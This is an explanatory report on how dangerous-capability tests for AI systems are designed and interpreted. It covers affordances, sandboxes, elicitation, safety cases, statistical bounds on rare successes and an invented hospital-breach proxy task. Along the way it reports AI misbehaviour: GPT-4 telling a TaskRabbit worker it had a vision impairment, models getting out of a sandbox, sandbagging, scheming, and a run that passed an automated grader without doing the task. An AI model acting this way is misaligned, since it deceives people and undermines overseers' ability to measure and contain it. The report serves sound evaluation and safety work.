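# Designing test environments for dangerous AI capabilities: affordances, sandboxes and the gap between tests and deployment

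## What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a weapon, or copying itself onto machines outside its developer's control. The evaluator gives the system a task, some tools and a contained place to work, then scores what it achieves. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A score depends on both the model and the environment it was tested in, and is difficult to interpret mainly because their effects are hard to separate.

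### One model, several scores

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, built at Fudan University from 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. In one track, an AI agent has to find and exploit flaws in the web applications. In the other, it starts from a single entry point and tries to spread through a network. The best performer was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's software for coding agents. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints in its instructions, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

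At the first level of the web track, the agent gets only the application's address. The second level adds which pages are vulnerable, and the third adds the type of each flaw. The network track adds a map of the network, then specific catalogued vulnerabilities and further hints. An insider could tell an attacker all of this, so the higher scores with hints roughly indicate what the model could do with a knowledgeable human helper. The comparison is rough because the hints were in the prompt and nobody answered the agent's questions while it worked.

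More time also raises scores. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which AISI and its partner Irregular let models work for much longer than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

Test results also depend on the software around the model. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared AI agents with human security testers. GPT-5 outperformed half of the humans when it ran in ARTEMIS, a program in which a supervisor model directs sub-agents. It outperformed only two of the humans in Codex and none in a third program, CyAgent. Running time may again explain part of the gap, because ARTEMIS's result covers ten hours of work and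 the other programs could not run that long.

### The basic terms

A *capability* is what a system can achieve when it tries, given stated resources. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical version of this definition, in which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The resources must be stated because GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% under one set of conditions and 33.0% under another. Reliability also matters because Liu and colleagues' agents were unstable from one run to the next.

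A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually politely refused requests for harmful content. Users who "jailbroke" it, by finding wording that got past the refusals, showed that it had been capable of producing the content all along but had a propensity not to.

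An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for acting that the environment gives the system, such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), internet access, money or a person willing to help. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. For example, an agent's mailbox is an affordance, while being allowed to send mail without a human's approval is a permission, and a test can get either one wrong.

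Evaluators usually run the agent in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems to a stated degree. Liu and colleagues' toolchain, for example, sets up each application or network in isolation and resets it between runs. Evaluators need to state the degree of isolation because sandboxes can fail, as one did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models got out of a test and into another company's systems. A *scaffold*, such as Codex or ARTEMIS, is the software that turns a model into an agent by handling its prompts, tool calls, memory and retries.

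*Elicitation* means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, scaffolding, extra compute or further training. Evaluators can easily do too little of it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step.

Refusals cause a related problem, because a model that declines to write an attack program scores zero, just like one that cannot write it. Using a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to comply without the usual refusals, removes that ambiguity. METR, a research non-profit, describes a cruder method in *The TaskRabbit example*. In its 2023 tests, when it was called ARC Evals, researchers stepped in by hand to get the agent past its refusals.

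The last of these terms, *threat model*, means a stated account of who would cause which harm, with what skills and resources, and by what steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks evaluators to name the actor, the harmful outcome and the bottleneck that the AI removes. Its nuclear example shows why the actor matters. A model may explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but an ordinary person has no centrifuges and so gets hardly any closer to a weapon. A state with scientists and a civilian nuclear industry might gain something from the same model.

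### What a system could do, can do, and could come to do

Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research trace the effects of AI systems on the world back through their causes. A system's effects come from its behaviour, which depends on the affordances available to it and on its capabilities and propensities. Those capabilities and propensities come from what it learned in training. The earlier causes are the compute and data used in training, the security around the system, the developer's decisions about training and deployment, and the institutions that govern those decisions. An auditor can look for assurance at each stage.

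The framework's distinction between three senses of "capability" is its most useful part for designing tests. To write these in set notation, let $C(A)$ be everything a system can do when its affordances are $A$, and let $A_0$ be the affordances it has now.

- Its *contextual* capabilities are $C(A_0)$: what it can do right now, where it is.
- Its *reachable* capabilities are the union of $C(A)$ over every $A$ that it could obtain by starting from $A_0$.
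- Its *absolute* capabilities are the union of $C(A)$ over any $A$ at all, whether or not the system could ever get there.

Each set contains the one before it. Giving a system more affordances enlarges the first two sets but not the third. Training can greatly enlarge the third, even if the system has no access to anything.

When ARC Evals tested GPT-4, the agent could not process images, so getting past a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, was outside its contextual capabilities. Without a browser or money, the task would have been outside its reachable capabilities too. It was still among the absolute capabilities, because GPT-4 could do it with some set of affordances, such as a person at hand to read the pictures. ARC Evals gave the agent a browser of sorts, an account on TaskRabbit (a website for hiring people for odd jobs) and a debit card with $250 on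 it, which brought the task at least close to the reachable set.

It is not entirely clear from METR's transcript how close the GPT-4 agent came to succeeding. The prompt told the agent to hire a human to open an account for it at a CAPTCHA-solving service. A researcher operated the browser, typing and clicking as the agent directed. The worker reported that the account was ready, but logging in required another CAPTCHA, and the agent proposed giving it to a second copy of itself, which would have been no better at reading images. The researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The agent then got one answer from the worker, but the site presented a second puzzle. When the worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot, the agent answered that it had a vision impairment. By the time it submitted his second answer, the CAPTCHA had expired,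 and the researcher ended the run.

The famous lie is some evidence about propensity, because the prompt as METR published it contains no instruction to deceive, although it does supply a false name. The run is much weaker evidence of capability. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) rightly stresses how much the researchers supplied, including the idea of hiring someone. It also calls the setting a tightly constrained sandbox, which is harder to accept because the website, the money and the worker were all real.

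The boundaries between the three sets are not sharp. Sharkey and colleagues count six-digit addition as reachable for a model that cannot do the sum but can browse to an online calculator. A calculator one click away could equally be counted as already available, which would make the addition contextual. Scaffolding is also hard to place, because the framework treats scaffolding prompts as part of the AI system but lists scaffolding among the things that determine the system's affordances.

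Absolute capability has a deeper problem, which is that no test could cover "any affordances at all". Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model might one day use future models as tools. A test can observe only $C(A_0)$ for the $A_0$ that the evaluator chose, plus whatever the agent manages to reach from there before the budget runs out. Deployment starts from a different $A_0$, and the developer can change it after the test by adding a tool or opening access to more people. For this reason, one of Sharkey and colleagues' main recommendations is to audit any proposal to change a system's affordances.

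### From informal pilots to thresholds

The TaskRabbit run was part of work that OpenAI invited before it released GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC Evals' parent organisation, early access to assess whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources. In preliminary experiments without any task-specific training, ARC found the model ineffective at this. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the work on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement, with no formal expectation that they would inform deployment. ARC Evals then turned its methods into a set of twelve tasks, which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* to study what they call autonomous replication and adaptation. Unlike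 in the earlier work, nobody helped an agent that got stuck.

Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes, made the general case for such tests in May 2023. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which assess propensity, and proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Capability tests therefore don't measure propensity. Good behaviour has to be shown separately, which they expected to be harder. They wanted evaluation results to guide decisions about whether to train a model further, whether and how to deploy it, how heavily to secure it, and what to tell outsiders.

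Google's report on its own models, *Gemini* (2023), describes the early use of a dangerous-capability testing programme that covers hacking, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation and situational awareness. The models had a command shell for the hacking challenges. They solved various entry-level challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. The situational-awareness tests measured whether the models could reason about and modify the computer systems around them. Without hints, the models generally failed to notice opportunities to do so.

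Since then, developers have written such tests into their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, levels at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Governments also use the results. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment in 2026, and it tracks the pace of progress on cyber tasks to inform how governments prepare.

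Thresholds make a misleading score more consequential. AISI gives a hypothetical example in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That difference could put the model over a threshold, in which case the evaluator's choice of token budget would have determined which safeguards the model needed.

### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

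A test *understates* a system when the system would achieve more in the world than it did in the test. A tight token budget can cause this, and testers sometimes set one deliberately. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold make the models look weaker than they are. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the measure it uses. When a model fails under a low cap, the failure is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

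*Overstatement* is the opposite error, in which a test records a success that would not count as one outside the test. Automatic scoring can cause it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. This finding applies only in part to dangerous capabilities, since an attacker has little reason to care whether an exploit is tidily formatted. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a more directly relevant case. In OpenAI's tests of autonomous replication, a few runs passed the automated grader, but people who read them found that the model had not done the task. In one example, it had started a web server with the proper interface but ignored the requirement to connect it to a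 working language model. OpenAI reported a score of 0% across 100 trials, which would have been higher if it had relied on the automated grader alone.

A single result can contain both errors. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated company networks and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that, so the token limit probably makes the results too low. But the networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with initial access. The same results may therefore be far too high as a forecast of an attack on a defended company, and AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities would translate to defended systems in the real world.

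## How a test result is turned into a limit on risk

When an agent breaks into a test network, the developer learns that it can do so under the conditions of the test, as long as the scoring was right and no person did the hard part. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat such a success as a lower bound, meaning the system can do at least this much.

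A failure tells the developer much less. To get from a failed test to the conclusion that the system is safe, the developer needs an argument like this:

1. If the system could cause the harm in deployment, it would have passed the test.
2. It did not pass the test.
3. Therefore, it could not cause the harm in deployment.

The test establishes only line 2, that the system failed. Line 1, that a dangerous system would have passed, depends on several premises. The task must be no harder than causing the harm it stands in for, since an agent could fail a harder task and still do damage. The evaluators must have got close to the model's best performance and run enough attempts to notice an ability that appears only rarely. The deployed system must also have no affordances that it lacked in the test. If any of these premises is false, a dangerous system could also fail the test.

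### Four steps from a test to a bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines these premises in detail. It defines a capability evaluation as one that sets an upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Establishing that bound is harder than reporting a test score, because the bound has to hold for attempts that nobody has made yet.

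The post divides the work into four steps. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would let people without security training break into the control systems of water companies. The developer first chooses a *risk metric*, such as the number of water companies these people would break into each year with the model's help.

It then constructs a *proxy task*. Testing on a working water company would be irresponsible, so the evaluators build copies of the software such companies use and leave known flaws in them. Redwood allows a proxy to consist of easier components of the harmful task, such as finding a flaw without having to exploit it. An easier proxy is the cautious choice, because a model that cannot find the flaw is unlikely to manage the whole attack.

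In the third step, *elicitation*, evaluators run a helpful-only version of the model on the proxy, with a good scaffold and a large token budget. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks evaluators who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use whichever performs best. If a new model is noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as following instructions and using the tools, the set-up is probably at fault.

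The last step is to *extrapolate* from the proxy to the risk metric. If the best agent solves 3% of the tasks, the developer can turn that into a number of break-ins only by estimating how many people would try, how many attempts each would make, how real systems differ from the copies, and how many attacks the defenders would stop, none of which the test measures. Mistakes in the earlier steps also affect the result. If real intruders got in by phoning an employee and asking for a password, a score on software flaws would put no limit on the number of break-ins, however good the elicitation had been.

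### What attackers could draw out and what deployment could unlock

A model might perform better in deployment than in the test because a user elicits more capability from it, or because deployment inputs trigger behaviour that the test inputs did not. Redwood matches a kind of elicitation to each possibility.

*Human-bounding elicitation* sets a limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. A red team plays the part of the adversary. The bound holds if the red team is at least as capable as the people it replaces, which can be judged mostly by comparing their labour and skills. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors that stands in for lone-wolf terrorists, whom it probably outnumbers and outclasses. If the open-source community publishes a better scaffold, both the terrorists and the red team can use it. Professional testers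 could also easily outperform the untrained intruders in the water example, but they might not outperform a state's intelligence service.

*Generalization-bounding elicitation* covers the case where nobody is trying to misuse the model. The model might have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on the test. It might also have kept some aversion to harmful tasks despite its helpful-only training, or imitated how a person would answer instead of working out the best answer. The evaluators therefore need a stand-in for the model itself that performs at least as well as the real model would if deployment brought out its full ability.

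One way to get this stand-in is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer then has to list the plausible ways the model could underperform and argue that the list is complete, that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. Training should remove any habit that shows up while it is happening. Aversion to harm is probably such a habit, so including some dangerous tasks in the training is likely to remove it. But a model that sandbagged only on the few tasks most important to its goals could keep doing so.

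Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works if a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, if training penalises it for doing so, and if the penalty changes its behaviour. Redwood gives reasons to doubt all three. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that sandbags on only one of the ten may never do so in training, and with so few tasks, splitting them at random does little to prevent this. Training cannot penalise underperformance when people can neither demonstrate the best performance nor recognise it. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy people could hold it below its own best. Researchers have deliberately weakened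 models to test how well fine-tuning recovers hidden ability.

The developer could also argue that sandbagging is unlikely. A model that sandbags might fall suspiciously below the trend of earlier models, or fail easy problems while solving hard ones. Sandbagging on fewer tasks is also less likely to disappear in training but easier to notice. Redwood's author did not think that the models of the time were capable of targeted sandbagging. A developer who relies on that judgement has to defend it again for each new model.

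### Inability safety cases

A developer can set out all these premises in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The method comes from older industries, and Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an *inability* case, in which the developer argues that the risk is acceptable because the system lacks the skills to do serious damage, whatever it attempts.

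*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a template of this kind for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. Most steps need a side-claim that the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one. The template also lists *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

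| Stage | Claim | Side-claim | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | This is among the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy task | The model stays below the apprentice's score on two sets of hacking exercises | The scores predict usefulness in real attacks | Evaluators have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on |
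| Evaluation | The model stayed below that score in every set-up that the evaluators tried | The evaluators got the model's best performance | Attackers keep better scaffolds or training data to themselves |

To set the passing score, evaluators need to know how well a non-expert and an apprentice do with only an internet search. Ideally they would find out by experiment, although participants may be less motivated than real attackers. Evaluators also need to test agents built on the model as well as conversations with it, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than they could by chatting with the model.

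Testing the easiest attacks first saves a lot of work. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI systems, which Barnett and Thiergart give reasons to doubt. They suggest, for example, that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. For unfamiliar kinds of cyberattack, the template relies instead on monitoring after release and on the developer being ready to take the model offline, which would be of little use for a model whose weights anyone can download.

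The template also assumes some side-claims without evidence, including the claim that it has identified every important cause of poor elicitation. It treats each claim as simply true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities instead. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is only about 66%.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that covered *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and its tests indicated that Gemini lacked them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026)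 that this conclusion depends on permissions and surroundings that the case does not specify.

The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not specify which tools the model would have or whether it would keep a memory between tasks. The reviewers wrote their own description of such a deployment, with 11 components, and concluded that the company had tested only one, the language model. The other components could make up for abilities the model lacks. The model could learn from stored notes and retrieved documents where it is running and who oversees it. A scaffold could chain together file reads and configuration changes that each look harmless, so the model would need less stealth of its own.

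The reviewers also point to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The loss required no stealth, only access to a privileged system whose controls failed. The accident undermines the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, though it is not evidence that Gemini could do similar damage. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment. They had little contact with Gemini's developer and could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

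### What ten failures are worth

Even with a perfect proxy and perfect elicitation, a small number of runs says little about rare successes. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ after $n$ failures is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent fails all ten of its attempts at a task, then with 95% confidence an evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 26%.

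If the agent's true success rate is 2% per attempt, it will still fail all ten runs about 82% of the time, since $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$. In 200 independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. Two hundred attempts are not many for a model with millions of users, or for one attacker who can leave an agent running overnight. To get the upper limit down to 2% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs to see 149 failures in a row. Showing with the same confidence that 200 attempts have at most a 1% chance of producing a success would take about 60,000 failures in a row.

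Reports of agent tests often give pass@$k$, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, describes this measure as an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities. The bound is optimistic for $k$ attempts or fewer, but someone who can make 200 attempts may well solve a larger share of tasks than pass@10 indicates.

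The 98% figure depends on the attempts being independent, meaning that each has a 2% chance of success whatever happened in the others. Suppose instead that 2% of companies have a flaw that the agent always finds, and that it can never get into the rest. The average success rate is still 2%. Someone who attacks 200 companies picked at random still has about a 98% chance of getting into at least one, but someone who attacks a single randomly picked company 200 times has only a 2% chance, because every attempt depends on whether that company has the flaw.

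In an attack with several stages, dependence can instead make the risk much greater than it looks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two stages, both of which succeed exactly when some hidden condition holds for the whole campaign. If that condition holds 2% of the time, an evaluator who tests the stages separately will measure a 2% success rate for each and multiply them to get 0.04% for the whole attack. The true rate is 2%, 50 times as high. Attempts are also not independent when attackers learn from their failures, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

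An evaluator's own runs can also fail for a shared reason. If a fault in the scaffold ruins all ten runs, the evaluator has in effect made one observation, and the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate after one failed run is 95%.

### Estimating rare successes

An agent that completes a task once in 10,000 runs will need 10,000 runs, on average, to do it once. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around this in 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their *milestone method* divides the task into stages $M_1, \dots, M_n$ that the agent must pass in order. The evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

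$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1) \cdots P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

If a task has four stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 runs, but evaluators see it pass any given stage about once in ten runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that an estimate built from the stage success rates varies no more between experiments than one based on runs of the whole task, if each stage is run as many times as the whole task would be.

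Splitting a task into milestones and multiplying the probabilities of passing each one can produce a very low limit on risk from only a few failures. In "Implement paper", a task in Phuong and colleagues' tests of self-proliferation, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From these 40 failures, the researchers calculated a 97.5% upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial. Forty failures at the whole task would have given a limit of about 9%. The two figures come from different statistical methods, but most of the gap comes from multiplying four small probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the agent must pass every milestone to complete the task.

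Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed this record to work out what it implies about a long campaign of attempts. They found that the answer depends on how much progress is lost after a failure. Suppose that the attacker has $B$ attempts, each at a single milestone, and that each attempt succeeds with a small probability $p$. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly $Bp^4$. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is roughly $(Bp)^4/4!$ when $Bp$ is small.

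The paper then calculates how many attempts the agent can make while the test record still shows, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing is at most 1%. If each failure erases all progress, the maximum is 169 attempts by a formula and 185 by a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the maximum is ten. The record is consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone, and at that rate an agent that kept its progress would almost certainly finish within 169 attempts.

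Many real attacks probably fall between these extremes. An intruder who has stolen a password can usually retry the next stage without stealing another, whereas one who sets off an alarm may lose all the access gained so far. A developer who wants to apply a milestone result to deployment therefore needs to know how defenders respond to a failed attempt, which the test does not measure. The calculation also assumes that the agent does no better from positions it reaches by itself than from those evaluators prepared for it.

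Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program or following clues through a set of folders. They ran GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, it was outside the interval for seven of the ten. In the folder task, the estimated success rate was 39%, but the agent succeeded 79% of the time. The agents were finding the answer by routes the milestones left out.

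The gap was proportionally largest for the one task the agent rarely solved, where the estimated success rate was 0.1% and the observed rate was 3%. Three successes in 100 runs are too few to measure the ratio precisely, and the agent solved each of the other tasks at least a quarter of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how large the error would be for a very rare and dangerous success. Underestimates are still a concern because they make a system look safer than it is.

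Phuong and colleagues' other method, *expert best-of-N*, uses human help to get an agent through a task it cannot finish alone. At each step the model writes several possible continuations, which the evaluators rank by how likely the model was to produce them. An expert chooses the first one that would make progress. If the chosen continuation is number $i$ on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by $1/(i(i+1))$. Choosing number 1 halves the estimate, and choosing number 3 divides it by 12.

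Halving the estimate when the model's most likely continuation was good enough is hard to justify, and the reductions multiply with each step. One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks asks the agent to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, with eight milestones. Eight halvings give 1 in 256, or about 0.4%, which matches the estimate they obtained, although the agent succeeded in 96% of its runs. Across the ten tasks, the estimates were all too low and had little relation to the actual success rates. Expert help may still show that a model comes close to completing a dangerous task, but the resulting probability should not be used as a limit on risk.

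### Can evaluations rule out catastrophic ability?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that no amount of such testing can establish an upper bound on what a system can do, because evaluators have no principled way to tell how close they have come to a model's best performance. In their main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw, in a test called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. An evaluator with only the first result could not have known that it was so far from the model's best.

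They add that a model might learn a missing skill from material it encounters while working on a task, so failing each component would not prove that it could never do the whole task. Evaluators can also test only for the threats they have thought of.

The Redwood post contains several possible replies to Barnett and Thiergart's paper, though it does not discuss the paper itself. One is to leave a *safety margin* by treating a model as dangerous well before its score reaches the level that would worry the developer. Imperfect elicitation is then tolerable if the error is smaller than the margin. Goemans and colleagues likewise recommend conservative thresholds in case attackers have better scaffolds or data. It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. To cover the Naptime result, a developer would have to treat a score of 5% as though it might be 71%, and could then clear only models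 that scored close to zero. Smaller margins may become reasonable if models depend less on scaffolding in future, which Barnett and Thiergart think possible but very uncertain.

Developers can also *repeat the tests*. Redwood proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and testing again as scaffolds and training methods improve. If the model's score rises, the developer can restrict or withdraw it, provided it has stayed on the developer's servers and has not been stolen or openly released. Retesting also works only if danger grows slowly compared with the interval between tests. Barnett and Thiergart say this isn't guaranteed, because the warning signs could appear at the same time as the dangerous ability.

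The most convincing reply is to use a red team stronger than the expected attacker. Evaluators don't need to find everything a model can do if they can find everything the attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart largely accept this argument in principle for misuse of existing models. Evaluators may have helpful-only models and fine-tuning access that attackers lack, at least until someone steals the weights. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real evaluators are good enough. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or failed to elicit the models' full capabilities. They expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are secret and so hard to compare with a red team's.

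A red team helps much less against a misaligned system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to draw out. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to cover this case. Redwood agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that it is weakest for skills people do not have, because people can't write training examples of such a skill and may not recognise it when they see it. A failed test can therefore support a fairly firm limit on what amateurs could do with a well-guarded model, but only a much weaker limit on what a highly capable system could do by itself.

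## How test environments are designed and isolated

Evaluators make most of the assumptions behind a limit on risk when they build the test environment. They decide which harm the task stands in for, what the agent can use, how to contain it and what counts as success. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the score.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would help criminals steal patient records from regional hospitals and demand money not to publish them. The example is invented, but its parts are ordinary.

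### From a threat to a task

The evaluator starts with the threat model, which is a gang of three criminals. They can rent servers, run common software and buy a hospital worker's stolen login, and they will spend up to $2,000 per hospital on the AI model. None of them can find a way through an unfamiliar network. The bottleneck is therefore getting from the stolen login to the patient database, and the gang would currently have to hire a skilled intruder to do it.

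Not everyone agrees that a test needs a risk model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises the Network's discussions, lists the use of risk models as an open question, since some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. AISI itself takes a firmer position, arguing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators cannot translate results into risk assessments without detailed risk models, though it admits that these often require highly sensitive information about threat actors. For dangerous capabilities, AISI is surely right, because without the gang the evaluator would have no reason to start the agent with a login or to stop it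 at $2,000.

For the proxy task, the evaluator builds a copy of a small hospital network with six machines, including a file server, an internal web application and a database of 5,000 made-up patients. The agent starts with an ordinary worker's login and has to retrieve one particular record. It must map the network, take over a more privileged account, exploit a publicly known flaw in the web application and query the database.

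This proxy leaves out a good deal, such as tricking employees and negotiating the ransom. Nobody defends the network either, but monitoring software records the alarms that a hospital's security staff would have seen, and the evaluator reports the number of alarms next to the score.

AISI asks evaluators to validate a proxy using evidence and help from domain experts. Here, two people who investigate hospital break-ins could compare the planted flaws with the ones they have seen at work. AISI has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A low score on this network therefore would not show that the model can't help the gang in other ways, such as by writing fraudulent emails.

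### What to withhold, simulate or supply

Next, the evaluator lists the affordances. For each one, there are three options: leave it out, provide an imitation, or provide the real thing.

| Affordance | Withhold | Simulate | Supply the real thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Understates any skill that depends on trial and error. Almost no risk. | Prepared replies may accept code that would fail, or reject code that would work. Little risk. | Errors and side effects are genuine. The code can damage the evaluator's own machines if isolation fails. |
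| Internet | Understates an attacker who can look things up, but stops the agent from finding published answers. Lowest risk. | A saved copy of manuals and software helps only if the evaluator guessed what the agent would need. | Closest to an attacker's position. The agent may find the solution online, and it can reach other people's systems. |
| Credentials | Understates attackers who buy or steal logins. | Logins that work only inside the test overstate the agent if they are too powerful or too easy to find. | Tests genuine access controls. A mistake exposes real accounts and data. |
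| Money | Rules out renting servers or buying tools. | A pretend shop may skip the identity and fraud checks that would stop a real purchase. | Shows whether sellers accept the agent's orders. The evaluator may lose money or pay criminals. |
| Other agents | Understates attacks that benefit from parallel work. | Scripted partners may be more cooperative, or duller, than real ones. | Shows real coordination and its failures. Costs rise, and the evaluator has more activity to watch. |
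| Human help | Understates an attacker who steps in when the agent gets stuck. | Fixed hints, or a model playing the helper, may give away more or less than a person would. | The helper may do the hard part unnoticed. An outsider may be deceived or harmed. |

Whether an option biases the result depends on the threat model. If the gang had no money, withholding money from the agent would introduce no error. Real affordances are not always the most accurate choice. A live internet connection gives the agent the same access as the gang, but it also lets the agent copy any posted solution to the test, and no such solution exists for a real hospital.

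In the hospital task, the evaluator lets the agent run real code, because the gang could do so and the attack depends on it. The evaluator simulates the internet with an offline library of software packages, manuals and public vulnerability reports. This probably understates what the agent can do a little, though the library does describe the flaw in the web application, which is public. All logins work only on the test network. The agent gets no money beyond its $2,000 budget for running the model, because the gang buys what it needs before the attack begins. The agent may start more copies of itself inside the sandbox, and they share that budget.

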